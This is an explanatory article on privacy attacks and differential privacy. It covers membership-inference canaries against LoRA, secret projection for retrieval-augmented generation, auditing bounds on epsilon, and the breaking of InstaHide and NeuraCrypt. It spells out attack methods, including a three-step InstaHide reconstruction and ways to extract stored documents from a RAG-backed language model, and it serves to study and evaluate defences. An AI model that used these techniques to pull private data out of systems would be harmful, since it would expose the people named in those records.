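The tester made a canary, a record designed to be easy to detect. Its image was random noise. To choose the label, the tester trained a reference model on the 5,000 images and picked the class to which the model gave the lowest probability for the noise image. A model is very unlikely to classify the canary correctly unless it was trained on it, so the canary's presence in the training data is easy to detect.

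Hu and colleagues then trained 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and computed each model's loss on the canary. A low loss suggests that the canary was in the training data. The AUC is the share of all pairs, one model of each kind, in which the model trained with the canary has the lower loss.

| Rank | Test accuracy, from scratch | AUC, from scratch | Test accuracy, pretrained | AUC, pretrained |
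|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 57.3% | 99.86% | 76.0% | 99.81% |
| 32 | 61.8% | 99.64% | 75.6% | 99.98% |
| 128 | 66.4% | 100.00% | 76.1% | 100.00% |
| 256 | 67.3% | 100.00% | 76.0% | 100.00% |
| 512 | 68.4% | 100.00% | 76.5% | 100.00% |

There are a million pairs, so even the lowest AUC, 99.64%, means that only about 3,600 were in the wrong order. Differential privacy limits how well any test can perform, so it also limits the AUC, to about e^ε/(1 + e^ε) when δ is tiny. At ε = 1 the maximum is 73%. An AUC of 99.64% implies an ε of at least about 5.6, apart from sampling error.

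The tester knows the other 5,000 images and the training procedure, and chooses the canary. This matches the observer in the definition of differential privacy. But the attack uses only the trained model's loss on one example. It doesn't need the weights or the random matrix A, which such an observer could also see, and it doesn't rely on the broken symmetry that the theorem uses.

Adding a little noise (standard deviation 0.1) before the projection made a visible difference in a smaller run with 200 models. At rank 16, the AUC was 78% and the test accuracy was 45%. At rank 512, the AUC was back at 100% and the test accuracy was 62%.

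Other researchers had found that LoRA makes membership inference less successful. Hu and colleagues see no contradiction with their own result, because an attack's success depends strongly on what the attacker knows and which record they target. Their tester knew all the other records and chose the most revealing example available, whereas attacks on ordinary records with less background knowledge can do much worse against the same kind of model.

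## What a failed attack does and does not show

Hu and colleagues' attack on LoRA detected their canary almost without error, but earlier attacks were less successful. Anyone who knew only those earlier attacks might have concluded that LoRA protects its training data. The same mistake is possible whenever the evidence for privacy is that attacks have failed, as it is for a recent proposal to protect document stores by projection alone.

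### A secret projection for document search

Companies often connect a language model to their own documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system converts each document and each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's and passes their text to the model with the question. Users never see the documents directly, but a well-chosen question can make the model copy out their text, including phone numbers.

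In *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, Dixi Yao, Tahseen Rabbani and Tian Li multiply every document and question embedding by the same secret Gaussian matrix. This projects each record separately, usually to k = 100 numbers, down from 2,048 for one of their models. They add no noise. The projection roughly preserves distances, so the search still finds relevant documents.

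The attacker in the study sends questions and reads the answers. The attacker knows that the system uses a projection but sees neither the matrix nor the embeddings, and the study excludes attempts to invert either one. In some attacks the attacker repeats a question up to ten times, and in others the attacker asks up to 200 questions, each based on the earlier answers.

| Measurement | No protection | Secret projection |
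|---|---|---|
| Personal items leaked from Enron emails, out of 4,576 | 217 | 3 |
| Passages recovered from HotpotQA documents, first multi-round attack | 60% | 3% |
| Passages recovered from HotpotQA documents, second multi-round attack | 75% | 0% |
| Membership leakage rate, European human rights cases | 99.6% | 0.7% |

Yao and colleagues do not claim differential privacy. They write for settings where nobody requires a formal guarantee, and they argue that one may be more than current attacks call for. They also point out that it can make answers less accurate and slower to produce. When the model Qwen3-4B answered questions about the human rights cases, its answers had an F1 score of 97.3 out of 100 against the references without protection and 95.4 with the projection. Two baselines with differential privacy scored between 85 and 94 for ε from 1 to 20, and one of them took about 30 times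 as long per answer. For a company that would otherwise use no protection, the projection lowers answer quality only slightly and stops most of what these attacks can extract.

A low attack score doesn't measure only how well a system protects its documents. The multi-round attacks also "recovered" 30% and 37% of the passages from a model with no document store. That model had no documents to leak, so part of its score must come from something else, perhaps text it memorised in its original training. The projected system, which does have the documents, scored 3% and 0%.

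The explanation for the protection is also incomplete. Yao and colleagues argue that projection slightly changes the ranking of documents, so the system sometimes retrieves a less sensitive neighbour of the best match. Suppose the best match has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the question and the runner-up 0.75. By their approximation, if the errors in the two similarities are independent, projecting to k = 100 dimensions reverses the order about 19% of the time. At k = 1,600 this falls to about 1 in 5,000. Unless many documents are nearly tied, leakage should then rise with k, but in their experiments it stayed the same. Something else may be stopping the attacks, and until researchers identify it, they can't predict which questions would get around it.

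### What an attack's success rate proves

The inequality that limits every test under differential privacy also works in reverse. If an attack has a known true-positive rate and false-positive rate, then

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ)/false-positive rate).

Suppose an attacker says "present" for 60% of the people in the data and 50% of the people outside it. With a negligible δ, this gives ε ≥ ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18. The attacker says "absent" for 50% of the people outside the data and 40% of those in it, so the same reasoning gives ε ≥ ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses the larger of the two bounds.

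An attack's success rates give only a lower bound on ε, so a weak attack doesn't show that ε is small. Suppose a hospital publishes its projected patient records XP together with the projection matrix P. An observer who knows the rest of Alice's record can then check with certainty whether she has diabetes, so ε is infinite. Another attacker might look only at the length of her projected row, because people with diabetes tend to have longer ones, and guess that she has diabetes 60% of the time when she does and 50% of the time when she doesn't. Those rates prove that ε is at least 0.22, which is consistent with an ε of 0.3, 30 or infinity.

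An attack can also seem to prove more than it does, because its rates are estimates. If the 60% and 50% rates each come from 1,000 trials, using 95% confidence limits reduces the lower bound on ε from 0.22 to 0.08. With 100 trials each, the result is compatible with ε = 0. Nasr and colleagues note that 1,000 trials can never prove more than ε ≥ 5.6, even if every guess is right.

They used such bounds to examine DP-SGD. For an image classifier with a proven ε of 4, a simple membership inference attack had a true-positive rate of 1.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. After allowing for sampling error, they could conclude only that ε ≥ 0.31. The gap could mean that the proof was too pessimistic or that the attack was weak.

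To find out, they gave the attacker more and more power. The attacker could first design the extra training image, then see the models from every stage of training, then insert a chosen gradient, and finally choose the whole data set. With all these powers, the measured ε matched the proven one, so the proof was tight and the 0.31 had reflected the attacker's limits. Attackers with realistic powers still did much worse, so people in a typical deployment may be safer than the proven ε suggests, but nobody has proved a smaller ε for that situation.

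Researchers who audit private software use attacks to disprove privacy claims, and *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* describes this as the goal of an audit. If an attack's two rates violate the inequality, the claimed (ε, δ) guarantee is false. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) applies this test to software libraries for differential privacy. An audit that finds no violation doesn't confirm the claim.

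The measured lower bound also depends on the attack. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) reports that replacing a simple attack with a stronger one tripled the lower bound in some cases for models trained with DP-SGD, although the training method was the same.

In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) add a filter that scores each training example and drops the ones that look unusual. Auditors choose canaries to be unusual, so the filter usually removes them, and the audited ε often falls to about 0. The proven ε stays the same. Modi and colleagues conclude that either the true ε is smaller than the theory predicts or current audits have a blind spot. They call the audited value a "moving target" because new attacks can raise it but never lower it.

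The membership result for document search is harder still to convert into a bound, because Yao and colleagues' table gives no false-positive rates. An attack that correctly flags 0.7% of stored documents proves nothing about ε if it also flags 0.7% of documents that aren't stored. If it flags only 0.01% of those, ε must be at least 4.2.

### Records that an average hides

Attack results are usually averages over many records, while differential privacy limits what an observer can learn about each one. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates the difference with a "defence" called name and shame, which publishes a 1 if one particular person is in the data and a 0 otherwise. With 50,000 records, the true-positive rate of any attack exceeds its false-positive rate by at most 1 in 50,000, so the defence passes the usual evaluation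 even though that person has no privacy.

The same pattern appears less starkly in real models. Aerni and colleagues examined ordinary image classifiers, each trained on half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Overall, a leading attack identified 4% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They used 20,000 trained models to measure the attack's success on each image. At the same false-positive rate, the attack detected the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The images most at risk were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

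In a document store, the equivalent of the boat on land is a document unlike any other. Suppose a company has a single contract that mentions a certain project, and an attacker asks about that project. The contract might have a similarity of 0.95 with the question, while every other document is below 0.2. Projection to 100 numbers has essentially no chance of reversing that order, so the system will retrieve the contract and put its full text in the prompt. The reordering that Yao and colleagues describe does not protect this document, and its leak would barely change a leakage rate averaged over thousands of items.

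Reordering has another weakness. When the system skips Alice's document, it retrieves someone else's, and that text may be just as sensitive.

Aerni and colleagues also re-tested five defences that lacked formal guarantees, using attacks adapted to each one and canaries that stood in for the most exposed records. Earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten. One defence, HAMP, randomises a model's reported confidence scores but keeps the classes in the same order. An attack that relies on confidence scores fails against it, but other researchers had already shown that attackers can get around this kind of masking by using only the predicted class.

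In the same tests, DP-SGD gave better protection than any of the five heuristic defences at similar accuracy. Its noise was set so low that its proven ε was too large to give a meaningful guarantee, so at that setting DP-SGD was also only a heuristic defence.

### Encodings that resisted their designers' attacks

InstaHide's history shows how quickly a record of failed attacks can change. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed it for hospitals and others who want to train a model on private images without revealing them. To encode an image, InstaHide adds it to several other images with random weights, then flips the sign of each pixel at random. The safest version combines two private images with four public ones. Apart from the public images and the sign flips, this is a mixing projection SX in which each row of S has only two non-zero entries.

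Huang and colleagues tried four attacks: reconstructing images from training gradients, training a neural network to undo the sign flips, averaging several encodings of the same image, and searching for the public images in the mix. The attacks largely failed. For example, the network corrected only about half of the flipped signs. Trying every combination of public images would have taken about 10²⁸ steps.

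On CIFAR-10, models trained on the encoded images reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 95% for ordinary training and 72% for a published DP-SGD result. Huang and colleagues did not present InstaHide as equal to standard encryption, and they released a public challenge to encourage stronger attacks.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, solved the challenge in the same year. It consisted of 5,000 encodings of 100 private images. Their attack has three steps:

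1. Take the absolute value of every pixel, which makes the sign flips irrelevant.
2. Train a neural network to recognise when two encodings contain the same private image, and group the encodings accordingly.
3. Treat each encoding as a noisy equation in the private images. Each pixel position then gives 5,000 equations with 100 unknowns, which a computer can solve approximately.

Carlini and colleagues recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 images. Huang and colleagues had recommended encoding each image afresh in every pass through the data, partly because they expected this to hinder attackers. Those repeated encodings gave Carlini and colleagues the equations they solved to recover the images. Mixing more images into each encoding, which was supposed to add security, made the attack stronger. Carlini and colleagues also describe a second attack that needs only one encoding of an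 image, if the attacker knows the public images.

Two proven limits also apply to other encodings. The first covers any encoding of a data set that lets others train a model with at least 51% accuracy on certain simple tasks. For some pair of data sets that differ in one example, an attacker can do better than guessing at which one was encoded, by an amount proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Differential privacy allows an advantage this small.

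The second limit is more serious and concerns schemes that encode each example separately. Suppose models can predict 100 unrelated yes-or-no properties from the encoded images, such as whether the picture shows an animal or was taken outdoors, and each model is right 75% of the time. Two random images differ in about 50 of these properties. An attacker who knows both images and sees the encoding of one can almost always tell which it is by running all the models and choosing the image that matches more of their answers. This is a version of the conflict between accurate distances and privacy, because an encoding that supports many tasks must contain enough information to distinguish its inputs.

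Projected embeddings have to support many tasks in the same sense, since they must indicate which documents answer which questions. The argument applies to someone who obtains the projected embeddings, but not directly to the attacker Yao and colleagues tested, who sees only text.

In *NeuraCrypt* (2021), researchers proposed hiding medical images with a secret neural network whose weights are random. The network applies a series of random matrices, with simple non-linear steps in between, and then shuffles the pieces of the image. The researchers wrote that their empirical results were not enough to prove privacy, and they also released a challenge.

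In *NeuraCrypt is not private* (2021), Carlini, Garg and colleagues matched all 14,643 images in the challenge to their encodings in under six hours on one machine. They first trained a classifier to judge whether an encoded piece came from a given piece of an original image. It was up to 80% accurate, where guessing would give 50%, and using it to match whole images got only a few percent of the pairs right. But every encoding used the same secret network, so they could refine the matches over several rounds and then estimate the network itself. About 60 correct pairs are enough to determine its 30 million weights. With a copy of the network, they could encode each original image and look for the result in the published set.

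### More outputs and more access

A weak attack can also become strong if the attacker can run it on many outputs. The attacker described earlier says "present" 60% of the time for people in the data and 50% of the time for others. If the same data produce 1,000 outputs with independent randomness, the attacker can run the test on each one and decide that Alice is present if at least 550 of the results are "present". This decision is right more than 99.9% of the time, whether or not Alice is in the data. Differential privacy has composition rules that add up the privacy losses from multiple outputs, but a test on a single output gives no way to calculate those losses.

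Yao and colleagues assume that their system blocks a question after ten repetitions, but attackers can rephrase it. The researchers acknowledge that large-scale testing remains to be done. At about 8 seconds per answer, a million questions would take 92 days on their setup, while a real service might receive billions a day. Attacks with 200 questions give little evidence of how much a patient attacker could collect over a year.

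The attacker's access may also change. If the company stores its projected embeddings with an outside provider, and the provider can match enough known documents to their rows and compute their original embeddings, it can recover the secret matrix with the known-record attack from the last section. It can then project the embedding of any other document and look for the result in the store. A membership test that succeeded 0.7% of the time through text answers would now be almost always right. The study explicitly excludes this situation, so such an attack would not contradict its findings, but a company that relies on the study has to keep the embeddings secret for as long as the documents are sensitive.

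Leaked embeddings or encoded images can't be recalled, so an attack invented next year could be used on data released today. A differential privacy guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks exist.

### What the label ε = 1 covers

A guarantee protects only the output that its proof covers, and the study of document search contains an example. One of its private baselines projects the document embeddings, shortens each one to length at most c, and adds Gaussian noise. Yao and colleagues credit this design to Blocki and colleagues, but noise after projection is the approach of Kenthapadi and colleagues. The other baseline uses private voting. For the human rights cases with Qwen3-4B, the system without protection had a leakage rate of 21.3% and the secret projection 2.1%. The baselines had these rates:

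| Baseline | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection with noise | 25.4% | 14.4% | 17.1% | 15.1% |
| Private voting | 2.8% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3.3% |

The projection with noise leaked more at ε = 1 than the system with no protection. The paper doesn't explain this, but its algorithm shows that the guarantee doesn't cover the answers. The noise protects the embeddings, which the system uses only to choose a document. The system then copies that document's original text into the prompt, so the answer isn't just post-processing of the noisy embeddings.

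Suppose Alice's phone number appears in only one of 10,000 documents. The answer can contain her number whenever the system retrieves that document, but if the document isn't in the store, the number can appear only by a lucky guess. An output that is practically impossible under one data set can have a probability of at most about δ under its neighbour. Here δ is 1 in 10,000, which is the chance that a random search would pick her document. If the model copies what it reads, any search that finds the right document more often than chance therefore breaks the claimed guarantee.

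At ε = 1, the search was probably close to random. The noise in the direction of the question has a standard deviation of 4.3c, while a document contributes at most c, so with 10,000 documents the noise largely determines which one ranks first. Consistent with this, the baseline's F1 score was 85.3, below the 90.2 that the same model reached with no documents. The leakage measure counts personal details from the documents, so a randomly chosen document can leak as much as the right one. If the search was near random, the noise changed whose details leaked without reducing how many did.

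This doesn't account for every result. On C4, a collection of web pages, the same baseline leaked nothing at ε = 1, while the secret projection leaked 23 items and the unprotected system 358. But the baseline's answers there were far less fluent than the other systems', and a model that produces garbled text copies little from its prompt.

The label is also wrong for repeated questions, even if we consider only the embeddings. The algorithm draws new noise for every question, so an observer who saw the noisy embeddings each time could average the noise away. By the exact formula for Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻⁴, the noise that the paper labels ε = 1 gives an ε of about 0.7 for one question, 2.6 for ten and 17 for 200. Drawing the noise once and storing the noisy embeddings would keep ε from growing with each question, because every later search would be post-processing. Yao and colleagues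 also chose c by trying nine values and reporting the best, which uses the private data again without counting that use toward ε.

The voting baseline divides the documents into 50 groups, has the model propose the next word from each group separately, and combines the proposals in a private vote. This is a better place for the privacy step. One document can influence only one group's vote, and the vote adds randomness after the model has read the text, so the randomness can protect the answer. The model has to run 50 times for every word, which explains most of the 30-fold slowdown.

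A guarantee can cover the right output and still be too weak to be useful. At ε = 20, the largest value in the study, differential privacy allows an answer to be 485 million times as likely with Alice's document as without it. The voting baseline's 3.3% leakage at that setting was measured by an attack, and the proof gives almost no assurance beyond that measurement.
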